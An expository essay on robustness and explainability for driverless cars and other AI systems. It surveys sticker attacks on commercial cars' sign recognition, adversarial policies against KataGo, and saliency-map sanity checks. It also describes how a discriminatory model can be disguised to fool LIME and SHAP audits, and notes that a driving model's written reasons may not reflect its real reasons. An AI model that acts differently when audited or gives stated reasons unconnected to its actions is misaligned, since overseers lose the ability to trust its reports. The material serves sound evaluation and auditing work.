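His first theorem also assumes that any realistic picture can be changed gradually into any other, with only realistic pictures in between. For example, a driver could film a stop sign while backing away until it is a speck, then drive up to a different speck that turns out to be a speed limit sign. The film can be divided into steps shorter than ε. If the system labels the first picture "stop" and this behaviour is trustworthy, the system must also label the second picture "stop", then the third, and so on up to the speed limit sign.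 A trustworthy behaviour must therefore occur on every realistic picture or on none.

The main theorem drops the assumption about gradual change and any fixed idea of distance. It uses four principles instead:

- **Factivity:** if the system shows a behaviour robustly, it shows it.
- **Robustness:** a trustworthy behaviour is robust wherever it occurs.
- **Countermodels:** if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent. A clear photograph of a cow, say, should be nowhere near a "stop".
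- **Moore-closure:** if labelling pictures "stop" is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that nobody can trick the system into "stop" with a small change.

Together they imply that a trustworthy behaviour has no borderline cases. Suppose there were a borderline case, meaning a picture that the system doesn't label "stop" although it labels a similar picture "stop". Somebody can trick the system on that picture. By Moore-closure and Countermodels, there must then be a picture on which somebody can *robustly* trick it. This is a contradiction, because neither that picture nor anything similar to it gets the label "stop", yet something similar to it does.

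This is harmless for some tasks. If every realistic picture of one sign is far from every realistic picture of another, there are no borderline pictures and a fixed margin is possible. When the categories blend into each other, the definition of robustness can't be met as it stands, and Hornischer considers two ways of loosening it.

One option is to let the margin vary, so that each input needs only some margin of its own, however small. The Countermodels principle then fails and the other principles still hold, but this definition of robustness is too weak. Suppose a network labels a picture "stop" when its score is above 0.9. The scores of typical networks change smoothly, so if a picture scores above 0.9, all sufficiently similar pictures do too. Every such network is therefore robust by this definition, however badly it was trained.

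The other idea is to require the same behaviour on most similar inputs, with closer ones counting for more. This can also avoid the trivial result by giving up Countermodels, and it doesn't make every network robust. Hornischer finds it the most promising but leaves open whether it is good enough. Randomized smoothing partly resembles both ideas. It samples nearby pictures, and its radius shrinks to zero as p falls to one half at the border between two labels.

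The theorem is a smaller problem for a car than it seems. The dangerous mistake is to read a stop sign as a speed limit, and engineers could separate the labels "stop" and "70" with a wide band of pictures labelled "unsure". Some pictures labelled "stop" would then lie close to pictures labelled "unsure", so "stop" would still fail Hornischer's test. But no picture labelled "stop" would lie close to one labelled "70", and the car could slow down whenever the label was "unsure".

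### Whether attackers need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues object to this whole line of work for a different reason. They argue that researchers present defenses of networks against small perturbations as security work, but have mostly studied simplified scenarios that don't match what real attackers do.

Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. His viewers don't mind if he crops the picture, adds a border or films it off a television, as real pirates do, so he has no reason to keep his changes too small to see. Likewise, somebody who wants cars to drive through a junction without stopping can cover the stop sign with a bag. Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who studies, for security reasons, a set of rules limiting attackers to give at least one convincing example of an attacker who would be bound by them.

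They also list what an attacker might have to respect, from strictest to loosest:

1. nobody can tell the altered input from the original;
2. the content survives, as with the boxing match;
3. the input looks like a real one and arouses no suspicion;
4. the input contains some required content, such as a cat, though not any particular cat;
5. anything goes.

A network that fails under tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who can make larger ones, since she can make the tiny ones too. Defenders of the research can point this out, but it justifies studying the attacks more than the defences, because a network with a certified radius of 1.16 has no guarantee against a cropped picture.

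A second, scientific defence of studying tiny perturbations is that they show networks don't see as people do, which is worth understanding whoever the attacker is. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are good reasons of this kind, but they criticise papers that claim to improve security.

Luca Arnaboldi, the security researcher, suggests another reason to care about attacks. He tells Green that he can't calculate the probability of an attacker putting a rock on the road, but that once it is there, it affects the vehicle in the same way as a rock that got there by accident. This reasoning works for rocks and stickers, but not for a precise pattern of pixel changes, which chance would almost never produce. In the example with σ = 0.5, random noise typically changes the picture by about 194 and the network still gets the label right 99% of the time, while the guarantee covers chosen changes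 only up to 1.16.

The best answer to the objection is to study attacks that somebody could carry out. Stickers on signs belong in the third category, since people see them often and don't find them suspicious.

### Stickers from the laboratory to the car park

The best-known sticker attack, RP₂, dates from 2018. *DARTS* (2018) reported drive-by tests in which altered signs fooled a research system in over 90% of the frames where it detected them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. New attacks keep appearing, but they are not always tested under realistic conditions. For example, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested signs printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones.

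The most informative test so far is in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. The researchers drove four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years at 5 mph past stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, so the researchers had five recognition functions to attack.

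They rebuilt the three published attacks that had seemed most likely to work, all designed to hide a sign. They made two versions of each, using two publicly available networks as stand-ins for the cars' secret software, and ran every combination three times. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to show the sign on its display.

| Attack | Success against other research networks, as first reported | Versions that fooled car 2's stop-sign function | Versions that fooled the other four functions |
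|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, and the rest never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attacks also ranked differently against the cars than in the laboratory. FTE, the most successful against research networks, fooled none of the cars, while RP₂, the least successful, reliably hid a stop sign from one of them.

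Wang and colleagues think memory is part of the explanation. Three of the cars stored a sign in memory after detecting it for one second and kept it there until they drove past its location, even if the sign had been hidden for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. If there are five such moments and each attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each one, the first hides a real sign 3% of the time and the second creates a false one 97% of the time.

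This is a good reason to distrust success rates that count single frames. It explains less about the results in the table, since the one car without this memory resisted every attack and the only successful attacks were on a car that had it.

The 6.67% average across cars is not very reassuring, because two old attacks succeeded against car 2 on every run. All the attacks were also designed without access to the cars, and someone who owned the same model could keep changing the stickers until they worked. However, a sign missing from the display doesn't necessarily mean the car would crash, and the experiment didn't test what a car would do at a real junction.

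### Go programs that lose to bad players

Researchers have given attackers this kind of access in the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so its training already included many attempts to beat it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes training an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters, and it had to follow the ordinary rules of Go. The first version won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Training it took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, but it worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all.

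When the researchers blocked that trick, a new adversary found a better one. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to defend in time. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned the trick and can beat several superhuman programs with it.

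Amateurs can learn the defence easily, so one would expect a superhuman program to learn it too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of teaching it and then trained new adversaries against each result:

| Defence | New adversary's wins | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practise on positions from known attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
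| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| Replace the network with a transformer, a different design | 78% | 65,536 |

Most of the successful adversaries used variations on the ring. People hardly notice the differences, but a program that had learned to stop one variation often lost to another.

The defences helped. After the nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to attacks it had practised against. Another adversary, trained from an early starting point with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them once they were known, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding them might eventually make a fully robust program possible.

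The results are strong evidence that excellent average performance doesn't imply good worst-case performance. KataGo's outstanding record against ordinary opponents didn't show how it would do against an opponent who had studied it. Similarly, the taxi's many miles without injuring anyone don't show how safe it would be if somebody started looking for ways to crash it.

Tseng and colleagues add that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than almost anywhere else, because the rules are fixed and the attacker has few moves. They expect that if engineers can't achieve it in Go, it will probably be harder still in open-ended real-world uses. Driving has some advantages over Go, though. A car can slow down or use a map that shows stop signs or a second kind of sensor, whereas a Go program can rely only on its own play. Few people on the road are trying to cause a crash, either.

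Attackers can interfere with a program's actions as well as its observations. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the adversary removes some of a program's available actions at chosen moments, as jamming a car's brakes would. In a family of small poker games, an adversary that chose which actions to remove gained 2.2 times the advantage of one that removed them at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times in a game with 5,531. The programs did not recover with further training.

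### What a failed search proves

Engineers can search for failures by training an adversary. They run similar searches on simulated roads, as in the highway tests that looked for the worst violations of the RSS rules. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method of searching for situations where a program plays badly against others. It needs neither access to the program's internal workings nor an adversary trained beforehand. It collects many different failures instead of only the worst one, which helps engineers fix more than one fault.

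When a system fails in simulation, engineers can examine the specific scene and check whether the failure also happens on a test track. When a search finds no failures, what engineers can conclude depends on how the search chose its scenes.

If engineers draw 10,000 scenes at random from a simulator and the car handles all of them, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such scenes. That figure applies to the road only if each kind of scene is as common there as in the simulator. A search that targets dangerous scenes is much better at finding rare failures, but if it finds none, engineers can't infer a failure rate, because the scenes weren't chosen at random.

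A failed search for attacks can make a system look robust when it isn't. In three of the nine rounds of the Go experiments, the new adversary did rather badly against the defender it was meant to beat, but the final adversary beat all three of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that the earlier adversaries had got stuck. KataGo's original training was also a kind of search for its own weaknesses, and it did not find the ring.

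When a search finds no failures, engineers can make that result more convincing by planting faults in the car's software and checking that the search finds them, as the verification competition did with planted counterexamples. This doesn't help with faults the simulator can't reproduce. If the simulator never produces camera glare, the search can't reveal that low sun hides a red light.

### Weather, new cities and shortcuts

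For most cars, natural changes in conditions are a more common problem than attacks. Higham uses the word "robustness" only for the ability to cope with these changes. Examples in Green's article include worn lane markings, dust on a lens and a stray reflection in a laser sensor.

Engineers usually test for such changes by measuring accuracy under the old conditions and again under the new ones. Suppose a network finds 99% of pedestrians in sunshine and 90% in fog. The 90% figure is more informative about driving in fog than any certified radius, but it is an average for the fog in the test. It doesn't cover thicker fog or fog at night, and we can't tell from it which pedestrians the network misses.

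Using the system can also cause these changes. Hornischer mentions a bank that uses software to decide on loans. Applicants learn what the software rewards and change their applications to suit it, so the software then assesses people who differ from those in its training data. Something similar could happen with cautious driverless cars if other drivers learn that they can always push in front of them.

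The hardest changes to test for are those nobody thinks to try. Hornischer gives the example of a network that seems to recognise cows perfectly but has learned to identify them by the grass around them, and fails when a cow stands somewhere else. A sign reader might likewise have learned to identify stop signs by a certain kind of hedge behind them. It would pass every test in the city where it was trained, in rain, fog or sunshine. Engineers who knew it was responding to the hedge would know to test it on stop signs without one.

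## How explanations are made and whether they are true to the system

Nobody can find the hedge by reading a network's parameters, so engineers use software designed to show what the network responded to in a particular picture. An explanation is faithful if it points to the hedge, which produced the output. An unfaithful explanation might point to the sign, and nobody would look further because the sign is what people expect to see.

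The main methods differ in what they need and what they produce:

| Method | What it needs | What it does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The network's parameters and one picture | Measures how much each pixel affects the score for a label | A heat map over the picture |
| LIME | One input and a way to run the model | Runs the model on altered copies and fits a simple formula to the answers | A weight for each feature |
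| Shapley values (SHAP) | The same, plus a baseline for comparison | Averages what each feature adds to the output | A share of the credit for each feature |
| Counterfactual | One input and a way to run the model | Searches for a small change that alters the output | "With £3,000 more income, the bank would have approved the loan" |
| Readable model | Training data | Trains a model that is small enough for a person to follow | The model's own rules |
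| Reasons from an agent program | The program's goals, plans and log | Traces an action back to the goals and conditions that led to it | "The robot took the long way because a box blocked the corridor" |

Researchers call saliency maps, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals post-hoc explanations, because they describe a finished model without changing it.

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, which is how much the score for "stop" would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the layers and sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, which gives a cleaner map. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map.

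LIME approximates the model near one input by a linear formula. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe how it chooses the formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

> Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model and the sum runs over altered copies x′ of the input. The factor π(x′) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises formulas that use many features. SHAP solves a problem of the same form, but takes its weights from game theory to guarantee that the scores have certain properties.

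Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input. Counterfactuals work best when the features mean something to people, as income does. For a photograph, the smallest change that turns "stop" into another label is an adversarial perturbation, which looks like faint noise and doesn't help a passenger understand the decision.

### Half the credit each

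Suppose a car's controller brakes only if a camera and a radar both detect an obstacle. Both of them fire and the car brakes. Count braking as 1 and not braking as 0, and take "neither sensor fires" as the baseline. To get the Shapley values, switch the sensors on one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each one changes the output:

| Order | Camera adds | Radar adds |
|---|---|---|
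| Camera, then radar | 0 | 1 |
| Radar, then camera | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Each sensor gets half the credit. The shares add up to 1, which is the difference between braking and not braking, and this seems a fair way to divide credit. But if the radar fails, the car won't brake at all, and a user can't tell that from these numbers. She might guess that it would brake half as hard.

Two quite different controllers would get the same scores:

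| Controller | Credit for each sensor | Braking if one sensor fails |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes only if both sensors fire | ½ | None |
| Brakes half as hard for each sensor that fires | ½ | Half |
| Brakes fully if either sensor fires | ½ | Full |

The choice of baseline also affects the explanation. If the baseline is the case where only the camera fires, the radar gets all the credit for the braking and the camera gets none, although the car would not have braked without the camera.

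One possible remedy is to score groups of features together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can avoid the problem. For the controller that needs both sensors, the pair could get all the credit. A more direct remedy is to switch the radar off and see what the car does.

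### What the impossibility theorems rule out

One might hope that the sensor example is a curiosity and that Shapley values are usually a good guide to what a model would do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that nobody can count on this for neural networks. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
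- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose an applicant uses her SHAP score for income to judge whether a higher income would raise or lower her chance of a loan. We can measure her rule for reading the score by adding its worst-case chance of recognising a model in which more income helps to its worst-case chance of recognising one in which it hurts. A coin flip has a chance of one half in each case, so its total is 1. The theorem is that no rule based only on the score can have a total above 1.

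The proof starts with two models that behave in opposite ways close to the applicant's income. Her score also depends on how each model treats the baseline cases, some of which lie further away, so adjusting each model's behavior there can make both produce the same score. Networks are flexible enough to represent both models, so she can't tell from the score which one she is dealing with.

This is a worst-case result, and a network trained on real data might not resemble the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each and computing explanations for 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and watched the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both at finding which way to change a feature and at detecting whether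 the network was sensitive to it. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The experiment treated single pixels as features, whereas people read heat maps by region, so the image result is less damaging than it sounds.

People do draw the conclusions that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. Values near zero don't establish that, and somebody who relied on this inference might change who gets into a trial. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it many times to find out.

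A further problem is that some features nearly always agree, as a good camera and a good radar do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If a company trains its network twice, it may get two equally accurate versions, one relying mainly on the camera and the other mainly on the radar. A faithful ranking would differ between them, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one version unless it leaves the order of the two sensors open. The core of the proof is four lines long and has been checked by software, so the remaining doubt is about how often real systems meet its assumption.

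### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map can also fail in a more basic way, by not depending on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, from the output layer back towards the input, and comparing the maps before and after. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change a great deal.

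Gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of the network they scrambled, as did maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. The signs of Integrated Gradients scores became unrelated to the originals almost at once, but the map still visibly showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, because the method multiplies gradients by the picture's own values.

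In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training pictures but doing no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, even though the network could not recognise new digits.

These maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a network. Given a picture of a stop sign, an edge detector would outline the octagon, and a viewer could mistake that outline for an explanation of how a network recognized the sign.

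Later work qualifies the result without overturning it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object and passed the modified test, so whether a method fails depends partly on the pictures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the original test and found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to scrambling. This fits the earlier results, since Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradients. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted the tests to networks that locate objects in a scene, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used them on a new design.

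A change in the map after somebody scrambles the network shows only that the map depends on the network in some way, and the map may still point to the wrong thing.

### Moving the tunnel

People also read more into a heat map than it contains. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Programs that learn the game often open a gap in the wall and send the ball through it to the bricks behind. A saliency map of one such program highlights the area around the gap. This doesn't establish that the program has learned to aim at gaps, though people may conclude that it has.

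Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this by editing the game. They used a version of Breakout that let them move objects directly, and mirrored the wall so that the gap was on the other side. A program that had learned to aim at gaps should treat the new gap like the old one. But the bright region did not reappear around the new gap, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well, so the original gap had not lit up simply because it was a gap.

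Explanations based on saliency maps were rarely checked against other evidence. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing programs that rested on these maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the program's behaviour, rather than only describing where it was "looking". Only three came with further evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that a program had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy.

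Moving the gap in the experiment produces a screen that could occur in play, whereas some saliency methods measure a region's importance by blurring it or painting it grey, which produces a screen the game could never show. A driving simulator allows the same kind of realistic test. If a saliency map suggests that the car braked for a pedestrian, an engineer can move the pedestrian to the other pavement, or remove her, and run the scene again.

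### Explanations that hide the reason

A company with a discriminatory system has a motive to deliberately hide the discrimination from explanation methods, and Slack and colleagues showed how it could. Their attack works because LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of a person's record, and these copies often don't look like real people's records. LIME, for example, adds random noise to each value.

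They built three systems that decided purely by race or gender. They then trained a second program to distinguish real records from altered copies. The disguised system used race or gender for anything that looked like a real person and an irrelevant feature for everything else. The results with one irrelevant feature were:

| Records | Real basis of the decisions | Explanations in which LIME was deceived | Explanations in which SHAP was deceived |
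|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in US communities | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the disguise and 0 afterwards, while the weight of the irrelevant feature went from 0 to 0.42. The disguises were less effective against SHAP. A disguise using two irrelevant features removed race from first place in only 67% of the Florida cases and 71% of the community cases. The disguises against SHAP also changed between 9% and 25% of the system's decisions, whereas those against LIME changed none.

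This is strong evidence against letting a company use LIME or SHAP to prove its fairness. It is weaker evidence against honest use of these tools, because the attack needs somebody to build the disguise. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but an auditor could more simply compare outcomes by race. The undisguised Florida system labelled every African American defendant, and nobody else, high-risk, and the version built to fool LIME made identical decisions, so this comparison would immediately reveal the bias in either one. The case supports Maya Krishnan's argument that auditors can find bias without explaining any single output.

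Without an auditor's kind of independent check, one might at least require explanations to be consistent. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two criteria:

- **Explanation method robustness:** a method gives similar explanations for similar models or cases, and different explanations for different ones.
- **Explanatory robustness:** several methods with the same goal agree about the same case, and don't go on agreeing when the case or the model changes.

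Engineers would check each method on its own before comparing methods, because methods that ignore the network could easily agree. Many of the earlier failures can be grouped under these criteria. Guided Backpropagation gave the same map for a trained network and a scrambled one. The identical scores for the three braking controllers look like the same kind of failure. Other studies that Schuster and Boge cite found that adding a constant to every pixel changed some maps even though the network's answer stayed the same, and that LIME and SHAP rarely agreed.

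Comparing methods would have caught some of the cheating, since Slack and colleagues found that systems disguised against LIME did not work on SHAP. But someone who knew about the comparison could try to build a disguise that works on both. Schuster and Boge offer no new experiments and accept that consistent explanations can be wrong, so their criteria are more useful for rejecting explanations than for accepting them.

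### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing in a 2019 article that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, rather than black-box models that are explained afterwards. A post-hoc explanation may not match what the model computes. One of her examples is a pair of nearly identical saliency maps for two completely different labels. When the model is a short list of rules, those rules are also the explanation, so the explanation always matches what the model computes.

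The three braking controllers show the appeal of readable models. Someone who can read the rule "brake only if both sensors fire" knows what happens when the radar fails, without needing any scores. Rudin's argument is also stronger if readable models are about as accurate as opaque ones. The studies Buijsman cites give that premise some support, since they found no clear trade-off between readability and accuracy.

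A readable rule can still be a bad one. A lender's rule might mention postcode and never race, yet treat people of different races very differently because they live in different places. A set of ten thousand rules is also no easier to follow than a network. Readable rules work best when somebody has already turned the raw data into meaningful features. In a car, a network usually has to do that, so even a readable braking rule depends on a network that nobody can read.

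In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define an explanation of an opaque model as a second model. They argue that the second model must differ meaningfully from the original, because if it were completely faithful, the original would no longer be opaque and would need no explanation. They conclude that every such explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Instead of relying on these explanations, they want experts to test systems' outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes.

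This argument shows that nobody should expect a simple account to be both complete and exact, but it does not rule out all post-hoc explanation. An explanation can leave out nearly everything and still be right about what it includes, as a street map is. The finding that the network no longer outputs "stop" when the hedge is removed describes very little of a network with millions of parameters. But it is true, anyone with the network can check it, and it is what the engineer needed to know.

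### Explanations that come with a proof

The verifiers that prove claims about networks can also prove claims about explanations. *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI* (Falconmore, 2022) develops a method that looks for a small set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the network's answer under any permitted change to the others. For a film review, the set might consist of a few words. The verifier proves that the network would still classify the review as positive if any of the other words were replaced with words of similar meaning.

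Shapley values did not show the difference between the braking controllers, but this kind of explanation lets a user see it at once. If the car needs both sensors to brake, the smallest set that guarantees braking is the camera and the radar together. If either sensor is enough, the set contains just one of them.

Falconmore uses the method to find biased decisions and debug wrong ones. It also repairs explanations from Anchors, a popular method without such guarantees, by adding the words needed to make them hold. The guarantees have the same limits as other proofs about networks, and they take a lot of computation. The networks in the experiments read reviews of at most about 100 words, and some searches did not finish within a two-hour limit. A camera picture has thousands of times as many inputs, so a proof of this kind for every frame is a long way off.

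### Reasons from goals and plans

A program that chooses its actions by explicit rules can explain them without approximation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) deals with programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). The programmer writes a tree with a goal at the top, different ways of achieving it below, and individual actions at the bottom. Each way has conditions, and the program has preferences among the different ways.

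His example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, decent coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card. Asked why, the software walks up the tree from that action and collects six reasons:

- the agent wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
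- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

That is more than most people want to hear about a staff card. Usually they want to know why the agent did one thing rather than another. If the question is why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the software drops every reason that applies equally to both and leaves two: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the full explanations kept growing with the complexity of the decision, while the typical contrastive one stayed about the same length once the full one had more than ten reasons. (Winikoff also tested the explanations on people, with mixed results.)

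Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, sketch how a rover patrolling a nuclear waste store might explain its decisions. All the sensor data goes through the component that makes the decisions, so the reasons are on record. If the rover goes to waypoint C instead of B, the operator can learn that the software had recorded an obstacle on the way to B. An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to a certain spot. The software tests the instruction without moving the rover and reports which rule blocks it, such as a minimum distance from the drums. This is useful for examining a safety rule before anybody breaks it, although the paper describes a design and not a working robot.

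These explanations are faithful because they list the conditions that the program actually checked. They can still be wrong about the world, for instance if the rover's vision software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest also showing the operator the camera image, so that the operator can catch the mistake. The explanations also don't cover how the vision software arrived at the belief that there was an obstacle. That software is a network, so engineers again have to rely on heat maps to explain its output.

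### Driving models that write down their reasons

Some recent driving models appear to remove this boundary by producing words and actions together. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, released in 2025, is one of them. Such a model takes in camera images and produces a short written reason along with the path it plans to drive. The result looks like an explanation from an agent program, but it comes about differently. A BDI program's reasons are conditions that it tested. A driving model's sentence is another output of the network, and the network could have learned to write plausible sentences and to plan good paths without the one having much to do with the other. (The reasoning text of language models raises the same problem.)

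Suppose the model writes "slowing for the cyclist" and slows down. There are at least three ways to measure whether the reason and the action agree, and they establish different things:

| Check | Passes if | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the planned path into a label, such as "slow down", and compare it with the sentence | The car slows down | It slows for a different reason |
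| Ask a person or another model whether the reason fits the scene | There is a cyclist worth slowing for | The cyclist had no effect on the path |
| Remove the cyclist from the scene and run the model again | The car no longer slows down | The model may respond differently in other scenes |

Of the three checks, removing the cyclist is the only one that tests whether the explanation is faithful. If the car was slowing for a red light further on, the explanation would still pass the other two. Developers can also train a model to make its explanations match its path. This is worth doing because a car that writes "slowing" while accelerating is faulty, but the training can raise the agreement score without making the stated reason the real one.

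Even the removal test can miss something the model responded to. If a cyclist and a red light are both ahead, the car might slow down for either, like the controller that brakes if either sensor fires. Removing the cyclist would then change nothing, even though the model had responded to her. The engineer has to remove the cyclist alone, the light alone, and then both.

### What engineers can still use

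Companies seem to use explanations mainly for internal checks. The Brookings article on the limits of explainability reports a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanations, based on interviews with about 30 people. Most of the explanations never reached the public. Engineers and research scientists used them as sanity checks and to find spurious correlations, such as the one between the hedge and the stop sign. The organisations struggled to give explanations to users, partly because of privacy risks and partly because they couldn't produce good enough information in real time.

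That study shows what organisations do, but not how many faults they found this way. Still, there are good reasons to expect explanations to be useful for debugging, even if criticism rules out their other uses. An engineer can treat a heat map as a hint. If it highlights the hedge, she can edit the hedge out of the picture, or photograph a stop sign in a car park, and see whether the network still recognises the sign. If the hint was wrong, she has lost an hour. She has the network and the data, can run as many tests as she likes, and has no reason to deceive herself as Slack and colleagues' imaginary company would deceive a regulator. Even Afroogh and colleagues grant that the tools are useful for debugging.

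A rejected loan applicant gets one explanation and can't run the model to see whether more income would have helped. If a SHAP score misleads her, she may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. A counterfactual explanation that the lender has to honour would serve her better, because the lender would bear the cost of an error.

Debugging with these maps doesn't work with every method, and it is better at finding possible faults than at confirming that the network has learned the right thing. An engineer who sees the hedge highlighted can test whether the network relies on it, but she learns very little from seeing the sign highlighted, because Guided Backpropagation would have traced the sign's edges whatever the network had learned.

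## What explanations do to people's reliance

An engineer who doubts a heat map can edit the picture and run the network again, but a doctor or a safety driver has to decide on the spot whether to follow the system, usually without any way to test it. Ferrario and Loi's case for explanations holds only if doctors who see them catch more of the system's mistakes. Researchers have run many experiments on how explanations affect people, but a good number measured only whether participants said they trusted the system.

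### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire, for example by rating the sentence "I trust the autonomous system" from 1 to 7. Agreement is how often they do what the system recommends. Researchers can measure both without knowing whether the system was right. To tell whether people rely on the system appropriately, researchers need to know the correct answers and include cases the system gets wrong.

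These measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose a system gives advice on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right about 80 of them. One group of people sees only the advice, and another group also sees explanations. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the system when it is right (80 cases) | 64 | 70 |
| Follow the system when it is wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 19 |
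| Agree with the system | 74 | 89 |
| Decide correctly | 74 | 71 |

With only two possible answers, anyone who overrules wrong advice gets the correct answer. The first group therefore gets 64 + 10 = 74 decisions right, and the second gets 70 + 1 = 71. A company that tracked only agreement would report a success, because agreement rises from 74 to 89. People in the second group might sincerely say that they trust the system more. But they make three more mistakes than the first group, because they follow nearly all of the bad advice, and this outweighs the benefit of following more of the good advice.

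Both groups would have done better by always following the system, which gives 80 correct decisions. People improve on the system only if they overrule it when it is wrong.

Explanations with this effect need not always do harm. If people keep the same habits but the system is right 90 times out of 100, the first group gets 77 decisions right on average and the second gets about 79. When the system is right more than about 86% of the time, the second group makes more correct decisions on average, although it catches only one mistake in 20 and the first group catches half. For a safety driver, whose whole job is to catch mistakes, the second group's habits are worse, because avoiding a few needless stops doesn't make up for missing a pedestrian.

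Agreement is also a weak measure of reliance, because people may agree with a system when they would have given the same answer anyway. In a better experiment, people answer on their own first, then see the system's advice and can change their answer. Researchers can then count how many people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

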